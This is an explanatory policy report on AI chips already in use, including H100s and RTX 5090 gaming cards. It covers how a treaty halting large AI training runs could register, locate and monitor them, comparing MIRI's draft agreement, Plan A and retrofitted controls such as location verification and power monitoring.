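# AI accelerators and gaming GPUs already in use, and how a halt on AI training could be enforced on them

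## Why chips already sold matter to a halt on AI training

A halt on AI training is an agreed stop, lasting years or decades, to training runs above a set size. In a training run, computers process vast amounts of data and adjust a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialized chips running for months. Using a finished model, called inference, takes far less hardware, and a halt could leave today's chatbots running.

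Plans for a halt on AI training usually rely on controlling hardware. The reasoning goes back at least to *AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which argues that chips are the best target for controls because general-purpose software, datasets and algorithms are poor ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty based on this approach. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as an extinction risk. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a little below the scale of many near-frontier models of 2025, and enforce the ban by tracking chips.

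A treaty halting AI training can control future chips at the factory, but not chips that have already shipped. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. Those chips work, their owners have paid for them, and hardly any came with a way for outsiders to see or limit what they do.

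### The hardware

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which is most of the work of training a model. The best known are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations. Others include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in late 2022. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the H100's average price between about $26,000 and $31,000, depending on the year. An H100 needs a data center's power and cooling, and it commonly sits in a server with seven others.

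Gaming GPUs are closely related to AI accelerators. Nvidia's accelerators descend from graphics chips, and its consumer cards carry the same sort of AI circuits alongside their graphics circuits. The RTX 5090, the top consumer card, shares the Blackwell name with the data-center line. In the comparison below, the H100's memory, links and power come from Nvidia's datasheet. The RTX 5090's memory comes from Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* page, and its bandwidth and power come from a listing by the workstation builder Puget Systems, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32GB*. Its speed comes from a weaker source, a third-party specification database, HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*.

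| | H100 | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090 as share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit arithmetic | 990 trillion operations per second | about 210 trillion | 21% |
| Memory | 80 GB | 32 GB | 40% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB per second | 1.79 TB per second | 53% |
| Fastest link to another chip | 900 GB per second | 128 GB per second | 14% |
| Maximum power draw | 700 W | 575 W | 82% |

The gaming card comes closest to the data-center chips in power and falls furthest behind them in links to other chips. Data-center chips pass data to each other through a dedicated connector called NVLink. Puget Systems lists no such connector for the RTX 5090, and Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5080* page, for the next card down, says "No" beside NVLink. Gaming cards in one machine have to exchange data through the ordinary expansion slot, so the table uses Nvidia's figure for the same type of slot on the H100.

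This matters little for games but a great deal for training, because a large model does not fit on one chip. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills 2,000 GB. Holding it takes 25 H100s or 63 RTX 5090s, and training needs considerably more memory for working data. Chips that share a model constantly exchange intermediate results, and after each batch of data they have to synchronize the new weights before starting the next. Slow links leave their arithmetic circuits idle. Training needs so much more bandwidth than inference that Scher and colleagues suggest slow cables as a control. They argue that, with the algorithms of 2025, chips on low-bandwidth connections could still serve existing models but could not do large-scale training.

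Older data-center chips lag mainly in speed. Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, so a chip five years behind the newest is about a tenth as fast. Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much as its P100 from 2016 and does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so one H100 does the work of about a hundred P100s. Part of that gain comes from lower-precision arithmetic.

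### FLOP, precision and the H100-equivalent

Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The two measures look alike in print, and people often confuse them.

A chip's speed depends on precision, meaning how many bits it uses to store each number. Fewer bits give coarser numbers and faster arithmetic, and as a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the speed. AI developers have moved from 32 bits down to 8 or 4. Advertised speeds often also assume "sparsity", meaning that half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip, which doubles the figure again.

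Comparing chips by their advertised speeds can be misleading. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, has about a fifth of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, but Nvidia's advertised figures make it look 85% as fast. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second for the RTX 5090 and 3,958 trillion for the H100, but the RTX 5090 figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and the H100 figure is for 8-bit, both with sparsity.

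To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, units of computing speed equal to one H100, but they don't all measure speed at the same precision. Scher and colleagues define the unit at 16 bits, as 990 trillion FLOP per second. Epoch AI uses peak 8-bit speed without sparsity because, according to its *AI Chip Sales*, the leading laboratories now widely train and run models in 8-bit formats. By Epoch AI's measure, one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of one, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025).

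Most accelerators count as about the same number of H100s whichever precision is used for the comparison, because lowering the precision speeds them up by about the same proportion as the H100. Gaming GPUs are an exception. According to HMC Tech's figures, the RTX 5090 runs at half speed when it multiplies 16-bit numbers and keeps the running totals at 32 bits, which is the safer practice in training. It therefore counts as about 0.21 of an H100 at 16 bits, but about 0.42 by its 8-bit integer speed. A million of these cards are 210,000 or 420,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the precision used, and any uncertainty about the number of cards widens that range.

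The H100-equivalent also leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy and has since built a separate index for inference that takes both into account. According to the list of findings in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on the new index, while plain 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A warehouse of gaming cards and a data center can have the same total in H100-equivalents but differ greatly in their ability to train a large model.

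### From chips to training runs

The size of a training run follows from four numbers:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a real training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory, for one another and for repairs. A common assumption is 40%, but Scher and colleagues use 50%, which they call "realistic but optimistic".

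An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, or about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP in a year at 40% utilization. OpenAI has never published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, but outside estimates put it near 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A training run of that size would take about 1,600 H100s for a year, or some 19,000 for a month.

GPT-4's training computation is now a small job for the largest data centers. Epoch AI puts the largest single site at 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. At the same utilization, and working on nothing else, the largest site would have needed about a week for that computation in August 2024 and two days in June 2025.

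Small differences in the assumptions change these answers a lot. Scher and colleagues calculate that a single H100 would take 11,691 days, or 32 years, to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which their ban begins. Under the assumptions in the GPT-4 example, the same chip would take 80 years. Their figure is lower because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, and slightly higher utilization. Any claim that some quantity of leftover hardware could or could not train a dangerous model should state the precision and utilization it assumes, because without them the estimate can be off by a factor of two or three in either direction. Scher and colleagues' draft counts either the operations in the format actually used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer gains no allowance by switching to lower-precision numbers.

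The factors in the formula (number of chips, chip speed and length of run) can substitute for one another. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of past growth in training computation to larger numbers of chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to faster chips. A halt would mostly cut off the supply of more and faster chips, but existing chips could still run for longer. A hundred H100s running continuously would complete GPT-4's training computation in 16 years. No company would bother with such a run today, because its rivals will have far more hardware by next year. During a halt meant to last decades, a 16-year run seems less absurd, provided the chips last that long.

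### Stock and flow

The sources agree that controlling the flow of new chips is easier than controlling the stock of chips already made. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that most of these chips come from a process that only two or three TSMC plants can run. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines, and three companies make most of the fast memory.

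The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, which calls stopping chip production "simple" and predicts that even an advanced country would need more than a decade to copy the supply chain. That probably underestimates China, which already has a partial supply chain. Huawei's chips made up about 6% of the 2025 total by Epoch AI's count. Still, it is manageable to watch a few dozen sites that are well known in the industry.

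The stock is another matter. It sits with cloud companies, AI laboratories, universities, start-ups and private buyers, and the party that owns a chip is often not the one using it: as Epoch AI notes, most developers of frontier AI do not own the chips they train on. The manufacturers cannot simply reach back into the hardware either. According to Scher and colleagues, current chips have no location-tracking firmware, and if a manufacturer wrote some, owners could decline to install it. The book's website reaches the same conclusion, that checking what existing chips are doing requires inspectors with physical access, and that remote checks would have to wait for new chips designed for the purpose. (MIRI's technical governance team had a hand in both texts, so they count as one opinion rather than two.)

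Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, not their share of the total. For a halt this seems right, so old chips would still matter even as newer ones make them a smaller share of all AI computing power. A training run that needs 1,600 chip-years needs just as many when newer chips elsewhere are under inspection, and if production stops, the old chips' share stops shrinking. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. On that trend, about three-fifths of all the AI computing power ever sold is less than a year old. If the trend holds, a halt that begins a year later starts with about two and a half times as much hardware to account for.

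### Four views and what divides them

Scher and colleagues would register the chips and gather them into a limited number of declared data centers where inspectors can monitor their use, exempting sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents. Advocates of retrofitting would add monitoring or limits to the chips, or to the equipment around them, so that owners could keep using them for permitted work. A harsher proposal is to destroy or decommission the chips, so that a party that abandons the halt must rebuild its hardware before it can train anything large. Skeptics of all three approaches hold that no authority can police the chips without unacceptable expense, intrusion on privacy and loss of political goodwill.

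These positions differ partly in how much intrusion people will accept to lower a risk, but much of the disagreement is over facts. One is how many capable chips exist and who holds them. Enforcing a halt would take inspectors if the chips are concentrated in a few hundred large buildings, and something closer to a police force if they are scattered through offices and homes. Another is how long the chips last. If most of them fail or become useless within several years, a long halt would outlast them, and there would be little reason to pay to destroy them.

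It also matters what gaming GPUs and older hardware can train. A registry limited to data centers would miss most gaming cards, and how serious that gap is depends on how much slow links and small memories limit what they can train. Finally, better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. The figure of 1,600 chip-years for GPT-4 reflects the methods of its day. If better methods cut the requirement tenfold, 160 H100s could train an equally capable model in a year.

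## The case for registering the chips and moving them into monitored data centers

People who want existing chips registered point out that inspectors cannot check how a chip is used unless they know where it is. They would let owners keep their chips and continue using them for permitted work, provided that authorities know where the chips are and can see roughly what they are running.

The idea has support outside MIRI. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, lists computing power among the most promising places to check what AI developers are doing, partly because governments can control the movement of hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways of confirming where chips are. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras, or the chips could prove their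 location remotely. Inspections could begin at once, but only if governments let foreign inspectors in.

### What a registry would record

A chip registry would need to record each chip's identifier, owner and location. Most manufacturers already give AI chips serial numbers, so the registry could start with those. A cryptographic key inside the chip would be better proof of identity.

Keeping the entries accurate is harder. The buyer and seller would both confirm each sale, and a company buying chips would have to name the people who control it. Cloud providers would report large rentals. Owners would report chips that break or go missing, and a large batch of losses would prompt an investigation.

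A single international body could hold the whole chip register, or each state could keep its own and share it. For nuclear material, states keep their own registers and send data to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Publishing the chip register would help outsiders spot gaps, but it would also show competitors and foreign militaries where the hardware is.

A refundable deposit could encourage honest reporting. A manufacturer might pay 5% of a chip's price, which the chip's owners would then collect in five yearly installments. For an H100 costing $30,000, the deposit would be $1,500, or $300 a year. That won't tempt anyone who badly wants to keep a chip secret, but an unclaimed installment would show that the registry had lost track of a chip.

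Most of these measures take effect when a chip is sold, so they suit future chips. For the millions already shipped, a registry has to start from old sales records and owners' declarations, and buyers of those chips paid no deposit that could be refunded.

Some people who don't want a halt also support modest versions of these measures. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US export-control agency keep track of sales of American chips and that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing power. In the same list, it recommends extending America's lead in AI.

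### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 goes much further than a registry. Two bodies would run it. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would make decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would receive the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits, and either council member could veto its decisions.

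Under the draft, developers need no permission for training runs below 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they must submit their training code, their data and an estimate of the computation, and they may use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Above 10²⁴, the draft bans training, with possible exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. Models that already exist may receive no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. By mid-2025, some 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them, so the draft is meant to limit how much people can improve these models rather than to prevent their use.

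These limits have little effect unless inspectors can find the hardware, which the treaty's Article V addresses. It applies to "covered chip clusters", defined as any set of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on the same job. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify, as would about 76 RTX 5090 gaming cards, measured at 16-bit precision.

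Once the agreement takes effect, each country has 120 days to locate every covered cluster within its borders and move it into a facility the country has declared to the technical body. By the same deadline, the country submits a register of the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect to one another. It then updates the register at least every 90 days.

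A country must give 14 days' notice of any planned chip transfer, at home or abroad, and wait for the technical body's approval. Inspectors may watch the move. Broken chips remain registered as working until the technical body certifies their destruction.

Governments would not have to take ownership of the chips or the data centers. Data centers above 10,000 H100-equivalents can generally stay in place and in private hands once inspectors have secured them and installed monitoring equipment. Clusters below 1,000 have to move into larger facilities, where their owners can use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft has no fixed rule for sizes in between, except that chips must move if nobody can secure their building. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could rely on eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

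The declared facilities also have to be few enough, and easy enough to reach, to inspect. The draft suggests that a team should be able to get to any of them within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether it matches the declaration. If they still can't tell whether the chips are doing something forbidden, the operator has to switch them off.

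Most of these duties have precedents in arms control. Inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear arms. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But those regimes deal mostly with governments and with an industry that was heavily regulated from the start. Article V has to be enforced within four months on universities, start-ups and anyone else with half a million dollars' worth of chips. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to locate the large data centers within days or weeks, but say that moving the smaller clusters could take longer because the facilities that receive them may first have to expand.

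### Why the limit is 16 H100s

The 16-chip limit follows from the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training, at twice the H100's 16-bit speed, and 50% utilization:

16 chips × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

At that speed, the 16 chips reach 10²² FLOP in about 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. At 16 bits and 40% utilization, they would need 18 days and five years.

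An unmonitored owner of 16 chips could therefore do small training runs easily, but a banned run would take two years. Scher and colleagues call the long run "somewhat impractical", which is fair for a company but less reassuring if the halt lasts several decades. Because the limit slows a banned run without preventing it, the risk depends heavily on how capable a model someone could train with 10²⁴ FLOP later in the halt. The draft would ban research into better algorithms to try to keep that capability from rising.

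Cost also influenced the choice of limit. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many, and a few old games consoles fall below the limit. According to the paper, the limit might have to drop, perhaps to eight. The initial limit isn't lower partly because smaller clusters are harder to find.

The table below uses the same assumptions for other cluster sizes. It also lists Scher and colleagues' proposed deadlines for authorities to register the clusters, counted from the start of the agreement.

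| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

A cluster of 1,000 chips would need 11.7 days to reach the banned amount of training, and authorities aim to register it by day 10. A cluster of 100 would need 117 days, and the target for registering it is day 100. If authorities kept to this schedule, an owner of either cluster who began a banned run on the first day would not have time to finish. The very largest sites could finish in an afternoon, so for them the plan depends on inspectors knowing the addresses beforehand and arriving on the first day.

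However, the schedule conflicts with the treaty's text. Article V gives countries 120 days to bring in every covered cluster, while the appendix on locating chips allows until the second year for clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. The later date is more believable, but it would leave an unknown number of small clusters in breach of the treaty for well over a year, and inspectors would struggle to distinguish owners who were slow from those who were hiding something.

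### Finding the chips

The best way to find chips depends on the size of the cluster. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents are visible from above because they cover a lot of ground, have their own electrical substations, and give off enough heat to show up on thermal images. Electricity records also reveal these sites, and Scher and colleagues expect governments to share those records more readily than other intelligence. Inspectors could then visit every site with unusually high electricity consumption, including aluminum smelters and desalination plants that have good reasons to use that much.

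For smaller sites, the search relies more on paperwork. Chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei know who bought from them, and so do server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Authorities would collect several years of their sales records and compare them with what owners have declared. They would also interview the people who build and maintain data centers, including the technicians who install the cooling. Scher and colleagues rate sales records as very useful to domestic authorities for clusters of 1,000 or more, but say authorities can't rely on them for clusters of 100 or 16.

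For the smallest clusters, authorities would depend on reporting laws, undercover operations, surveillance of the black market and payments to owners who bring their chips in. Visits help less because inspectors need an address first. Scher and colleagues list no useful method for a single chip.

They think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. They call the prospects unclear at 1,000 chips, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Their own limit of 16 chips is well within that last range. These are one team's judgments, not the results of trial searches.

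A search could miss most of the small clusters and still find most of the chips, because AI hardware is concentrated in relatively few places. Scher and colleagues therefore expect the early deadlines to bring in the great majority of computing power even while most individual clusters remain unregistered. They support this by fitting a Pareto distribution, a curve in which a few very large members hold most of the total, to data on AI supercomputers. This approach is reasonable for the largest clusters, but it provides much weaker evidence about clusters of 20 or 50 chips, which are too small to count as supercomputers.

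Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have probably entered China illegally. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* cites reports of shipments in 2025 worth at least several billion dollars, or tens of thousands of chips. The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI gives a minimum for one year, while Scher and colleagues are guessing at the total so far. But a tenfold range for the industry's best-known smuggling route suggests that sales records don't show where many chips go after the first buyer.

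### Chips below the limit

Under the draft, a set of 16 or fewer H100-equivalents can stay where it is without being monitored. Owners may not combine or network such sets into something larger, rearrange them to avoid monitoring, or use them for banned training. Countries must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and to detect new clusters being assembled, but they don't have to register every chip.

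Scher and colleagues considered but decided against stricter rules, including formal registration of all such chips and sales. They don't expect many chips to remain outside the clusters once authorities have cataloged them, and they count on whistleblowers to report new clusters. This expectation is plausible for H100s, which need a data center around them, but much less so for gaming GPUs. An RTX 5090 counts as less than half an H100, so someone buying a single card would fall below even the level at which countries monitor sales.

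Defenders of chip controls usually answer that consumer hardware doesn't matter. Scott Alexander argues this in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which is about a different plan that also concentrates on AI chips. He notes that an H100 costs $40,000, so one can be fairly sure a cheaper device doesn't contain one. He also argues that combining hundreds of small chips to match an H100 would be uneconomic, because slow communication and small memories make each chip far less useful than its raw speed suggests.

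This argument is convincing for phones and laptops, but it overstates the gap for the top gaming cards. About five RTX 5090s, not hundreds, match an H100's raw speed at 16 bits. Slow links and small memories do handicap these cards, but poor value for money deters a business more than it deters someone who can't legally get anything better.

### Plan A

Alexander was defending *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story of how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. The group thinks superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. It presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast.

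Unlike MIRI's draft, Plan A lets companies keep training more capable models, under a ceiling that the two governments raise together until a pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. But it needs the same inventory of chips. Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario but speaks only for himself, outlines the scheme in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate all the existing ones by spotting large data centers and checking the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Then they move the chips to licensed data centers called whitesites, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's sites. The monitoring equipment for whitesites does not exist yet, and Alexander expects it to take one or two years to develop.

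Astral Codex Ten uses the figure 98.5% in two ways. It first says the planners expect governments to find 98.5% of all existing chips. A few paragraphs later, it says the United States can be confident that at least 98.5% of *China's* chips are in inspected sites.

Plan A's modeling of secret projects suggests that the 98.5% is a share of the world total. The modeling assumes that China begins a competent effort to divert chips a year before the deal, and that American enforcement is also competent. With 80% confidence, it estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 98.5% appears to be roughly what remains after subtracting the upper end of that range. If so, the second reading is far too generous. If China held a tenth of the world's AI computing power, 1.4% of the world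 total would be 14% of China's, and the United States could vouch for only 86% of Chinese chips.

A registry that missed even a small percentage of chips would miss a lot of hardware. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Missing 1.5% of them would have left 225,000 untracked, enough to repeat GPT-4's training computation in about three days.

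Both plans rely on the same evidence that the chips can be found, namely that data centers are large and manufacturers keep records. Scher and colleagues also thank Kokotajlo for feedback on their draft, so the two plans are not separate confirmations.

### Will new chips make the old ones irrelevant?

Scher and colleagues argue that what matters is the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This is their reply to the objection that today's chips aren't worth years of searching because production is growing so fast that they will soon be a small part of the total. The reply fits the rest of their draft, under which inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared facility, and production would stop wherever they couldn't. New chips would therefore add to the monitored total without changing the number of unmonitored ones.

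The objection has more force against Plan A, where progress continues. A secret project there is dangerous mainly if it can overtake the legal ones, so its relative size matters. The planners let legal computing power grow while restraining research on algorithms, because better algorithms, unlike chips, can leak to a secret project. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The planners think such a project would need more than a decade to achieve anything decisive.

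The same 500,000 chips would be far more worrying under a halt, because no legal project would be pulling ahead of them and they could reach MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about half an hour. Plan A could still work even if enough chips stayed hidden to defeat a halt, so its estimate of what authorities can find is not evidence that the search would be good enough for MIRI's purposes.

### Could a state hide chips from its own inventory?

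Domestic searches for chips depend on the government conducting them wanting to succeed. Scher and colleagues treat the possibility that it doesn't as a central problem. They expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They argue that voluntary declarations would therefore not be enough, and that mutual suspicion could bring the agreement down even if neither side cheated.

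Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China check each other. Their intelligence agencies would start estimating the other country's chip stocks before the agreement takes effect, so that each government could check the other's first register against its own estimate. Afterward, either could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. Whistleblowers matter more here than in domestic searches, since even a secretive state project needs many staff. Scher and colleagues also argue that a classified program has probably bought chips through traceable channels at some point, so foreign inspectors could learn a good deal from samples of sales data.

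Sales data seems the weakest of these when the suspect is a state with its own chip industry. The United States can get Nvidia's records, but Huawei's are in China, where Epoch AI finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. Smuggled chips are missing from both countries' official records. Undercover operations are useful at home but ruled out abroad because they would violate another country's sovereignty. The draft also gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, such as those of militaries and intelligence agencies, and compensates with more automated monitoring. Neither power would sign without some such concession, but these facilities are also the most natural places for a secret project.

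Timing may matter more than any single method. Scher and colleagues think governments probably don't have large secret facilities today but could build them as they come to see AI as a strategic asset. A register compiled before then would start from nearly complete public information. Plan A's estimate assumes that China gets only a year's head start, and a longer one would presumably let it hide more.

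A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that governments can probably run larger and better-informed secret projects than anyone else. If researchers found a very efficient way to build superintelligence and both governments in the deal knew of it, the reader argued, either could use it on hidden chips without the other noticing. In that case, the deal would hold only if each government feared the technology enough to refrain on its own. An inventory that misses one chip in a hundred can support an agreement as long as dangerous training takes a great many chips, but it becomes less useful as the number needed falls.

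## The case for retrofitting the chips with controls

MIRI's draft treaty would require the owners of smaller clusters to send their chips to someone else's data center. Advocates of retrofitting would instead add controls, either in the chips or on the racks around them, to report or block forbidden training. A hospital or a start-up could then keep its servers where they are and go on using them for permitted work.

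Owners lose less if their chips are retrofitted, so they have less reason to hide them. Governments could also tighten or relax the rules without moving any servers. Manufacturers might gain too, by facing fewer export restrictions. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that a government able to monitor how chips are used would have less need to restrict exports, although they concede that it might first have to be extremely confident in that monitoring.

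Most of the research concerns chips not yet built, and retrofitting comes up mainly as a way to deal with older hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that devices attached to the outside of chips could be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable, but that chips with poor built-in security may need replacing.

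### Checking location by signal delay

The simplest retrofit is a software update that lets a chip show roughly where it is. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip replies with proof of its identity, signed with a cryptographic key in its hardware, and the landmark measures how long the round trip took. No signal travels faster than light, so the time puts a limit on the distance:

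maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a chip's reply 5 milliseconds after sending it a request, the chip is at most 750 km away. It could be in Malaysia but not in mainland China, whose nearest point is more than 2,000 km from Singapore.

Cable detours and busy routers delay the reply, so they can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. Each extra millisecond widens the circle by 150 km, or 93 miles. The CAIS Action Fund's advocacy page *The Chip Security Act* puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives a third-hand figure from CSET of about 20 miles at best. An accuracy of 20 miles allows only a fifth of a millisecond of unexplained delay, so landmarks have to be close to the chips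 they check. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a software-only system for verifying chips' locations would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Chips that can already prove their identity need no new parts. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s.

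Not every data-center chip qualifies, though. Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, supports its Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips get attestation, which checks signed proof of identity. The H100 demonstration suggests that Nvidia could extend attestation to Hopper chips. The service doesn't support gaming cards or chips older than Hopper.

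Knowing which country a chip is in is often enough for export control, but not for enforcing a halt. A circle with a radius of 20 miles covers about 1,250 square miles, roughly the size of Rhode Island, and may contain many data centers. A landmark would detect a registered server being shipped abroad, but not one being moved to a warehouse across town. A location check also can't show who is using a chip or what it is computing. Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted, which makes the check more useful against smugglers than against states.

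Retrofitting offers an inspectorate a cheap way to update a chip registry. Under the draft treaty, countries would update their registries every 90 days, whereas software could check the same chips daily and leave inspectors to deal with those that have moved or stopped responding.

### Monitoring equipment and sealed enclosures

Checking what a chip is doing requires equipment around it. Baker and colleagues describe two main types, and neither involves changing the chip.

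The first is a network tap, a device that copies the data passing between chips. The operator declares what work the cluster is doing, and inspectors compare the traffic with that declaration. A large training run should be hard to hide because its chips constantly exchange data. In principle, a tap could show that a cluster ran only the declared work, but Baker and colleagues list that analysis as an unsolved research problem. The strongest versions of the tap would also need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

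The other type is a sensor that measures something physical, usually electricity use. A power reading alone is weak evidence of whether a chip is training a model or simulating the climate, so Baker and colleagues would combine it with spot checks. Trusted computers, physically secured so that both sides can rely on them, would rerun samples of the declared work to confirm that it was real. Inspectors would then add up the declared work and check whether it accounts for everything the site could have computed.

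For example, 1,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, which is the size at which MIRI's ban begins. If the power meter shows a full month's activity and the declared work accounts for only half of it, 5 × 10²³ FLOP are unaccounted for. The calculation depends on the estimate of utilization, so an operator who claimed 30% while achieving 40% could hide a quarter of the work.

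Software can also try to recognize training from its pattern of power and network use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But those tests were done in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who disguise their work. Ansari also found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms. Both gaps matter for a halt because a monitor has to distinguish forbidden training from the permitted inference running alongside it.

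Taps and sensors depend on physical security, because they are of little use if the operator can bypass them. A sealed enclosure around the server would show whether anyone had opened it, as the IAEA's seals do for nuclear material. But servers break down, and someone would have to witness each repair and reseal the enclosure. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things that still need to be designed and manufactured.

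Small sites are another difficulty. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to thousands of AI chips running for months. The owners who would gain most from retrofitting have only a few dozen or a few hundred chips, and for them a set of taps, sensors, seals and trusted computers could cost a lot relative to the hardware. Harack, Trager and colleagues plan for small data centers as well as large ones in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report. They want added verification hardware inside each data center and a separate data center, trusted by both sides, to process the confidential results.

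### Slow links

The slow cables that Scher and colleagues suggest are a much cruder control, and they wouldn't require anyone to analyze the chips' work. They would limit the links between servers but not the fast links inside each server.

An eight-chip H100 server has 640 GB of memory, enough to hold a trained model with 300 billion weights at two bytes each. Once the model is loaded, the server only has to receive questions and send back answers. A thousand-word answer takes up a few kilobytes, so a slow connection is easily enough.

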